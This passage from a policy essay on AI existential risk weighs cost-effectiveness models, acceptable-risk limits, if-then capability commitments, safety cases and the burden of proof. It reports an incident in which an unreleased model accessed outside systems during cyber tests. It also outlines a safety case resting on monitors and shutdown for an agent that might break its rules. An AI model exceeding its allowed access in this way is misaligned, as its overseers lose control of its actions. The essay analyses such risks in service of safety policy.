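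Thorstad also complains that such models leave out other risks. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one version of their model, which assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, each year of life saved would cost $0.125 to $5. But if the total risk from all hazards is 20% a century, humanity will last only about five centuries on average, so preventing one catastrophe saves far fewer future lives. The cost per year of life then rises to $50 to $200, or to $250 to $1,000 if the spending reduces the risk only in this century. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

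This means that the more dangerous the world is, the less future generations gain from removing any one danger. With a total risk of 1% a century, the last range would be only $13 to $50, and the biological programme would again beat the charities. Thorstad's remaining criticism is that these models neglect how populations change. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below Bostrom's billion.

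These results depend on several assumptions. Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, values the future by adding up everyone's welfare, and keeps the risk the same in each century unless somebody intervenes. He mostly sets aside the "time of perils" hypothesis, under which the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a low level. Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one. If humanity survives this century, it could then expect to last about 6,300 of the next 10,000 centuries, and most of the lost value would return. People who think the danger from AI is concentrated in the years when very capable systems first appear may believe something like this, but they would need to show that the risk will fall afterwards.

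Extinction would kill everyone alive, so the case for preventing it doesn't rest only on future generations. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. If a measure cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth, a sceptic who puts that chance at 0.1% should expect it to save 800,000 of today's eight billion people. At $5,000 a life, the measure would be worth up to $4 billion. For someone who puts the chance at 20%, it would be worth up to $800 billion. Concern for future generations would increase both figures, but the sceptic could justify a large programme without it.

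### Limits on risk

Some researchers have tried to set a maximum acceptable risk. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) derived limits from three obligations, including fairness and keeping options open for future people. All the limits were 10⁻²⁰ or lower. Natural hazards alone almost certainly put humanity above this level of risk, if its natural extinction rate is anything like that of other mammals. No safety argument could show that AI meets the limit, because the chance of an error in the argument would be far larger than 10⁻²⁰.

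Tonn and Stiefel (2014) ask what society should do once its estimates of extinction risk exceed an acceptable limit. They describe six levels of action, from doing nothing to an extreme war footing in which countries organise their economies around preventing extinction. In their framework, the right level depends on the lower and upper probabilities of extinction over 1,000 years and on which of three perspectives people take: no regrets, fairness, or maintaining options.

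Suppose the highest risk society will accept is 5%. If the lower and upper probabilities are 10% and 20%, the risk is too high throughout that range, and the remaining question is how much to sacrifice. If they are 0.1% and 20%, the risk may or may not be too high. Someone who wants to avoid regrets could support measures that have other benefits, such as better disease monitoring, while someone who cares most about keeping options open could go further, since extinction would end them all. This approach is more informative than a single limit, but people can still disagree about how cautious to be.

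Governments already use numerical limits to decide what to plan for. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Even the sceptical forecasters' median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is about 1 in 64,000 a year when spread evenly over the period. That is above the minimum likelihood, but the two-year horizon could still exclude the risk.

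### If-then commitments

AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which depend on what a system can do rather than on the probability of a catastrophe. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises in advance to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the company won't release it without much stronger safeguards. A sceptic and a worried expert can both agree to this commitment, because the sceptic doesn't expect the condition to be met soon.

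METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve company-wide policies like this and traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers made safety commitments of this kind. Jackson and colleagues connect such thresholds to an older tradition of banning some risks outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons and landmines.

These commitments also help with what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, and one that waits for firm evidence may act too late. An if-then rule lets decision-makers debate what to do in advance and take the burdensome step only once the evidence arrives.

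Choosing a threshold still involves an implicit judgment about probability. A company that freely releases every model below a certain level is assuming that such models add little risk and that its tests would reveal the capability. Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ substantially between developers, that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and that competition tends to defeat voluntary restraint. They want governments to be able to verify and enforce the commitments, and to decide well in advance who would act and with what legal powers.

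The response also has to be ready when the condition is met. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its safety rules. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during the company's own cyber tests. The pause shows that a company will sometimes delay its own training for safety. But OpenAI was rewriting its rules after the incident, and an if-then commitment is meant to settle the response beforehand.

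### Who should have to prove what

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety rules based on what AI systems can do. Such rules could require safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

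In a safety case for an AI agent, the main claim might be that the agent can't cause serious damage even if it breaks its rules. The developer could divide this into claims that monitors will notice, that staff can shut the agent down in time, and that it has no access to vital systems. Each would need evidence, such as the results of drills. A regulator could then look for a single weakness that would defeat all three. The main effect of a safety case is to make the developer argue that the system is acceptably safe. It doesn't settle disagreements about probability, because someone must still judge how much risk to allow.

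Narayanan and Kapoor would instead require anyone who wants restrictions to justify their estimate of the risk, because they hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their argument is serious for measures such as banning the release of open AI models, which would hurt some people and companies much more than others. But a developer's belief that its system is safe can be just as controversial, and the people who would die if it was wrong haven't agreed to the risk. The developer also knows most about the system and profits from releasing it.

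The burden of proof can depend on the losses a measure would cause. If we ignore the possibility of another disaster, the table's losses justify safety tests once the chance of AI catastrophe is above about 1.6%, but the chance must be above about 7.9% before a long pause is better than carrying on. A government should therefore ask for stronger evidence before it imposes a pause than before it requires tests, and stronger evidence still for a ban that would be hard to reverse. Likewise, a company that wants to release a slightly improved chatbot should have less to prove than one that wants to give AI agents control of a power grid.
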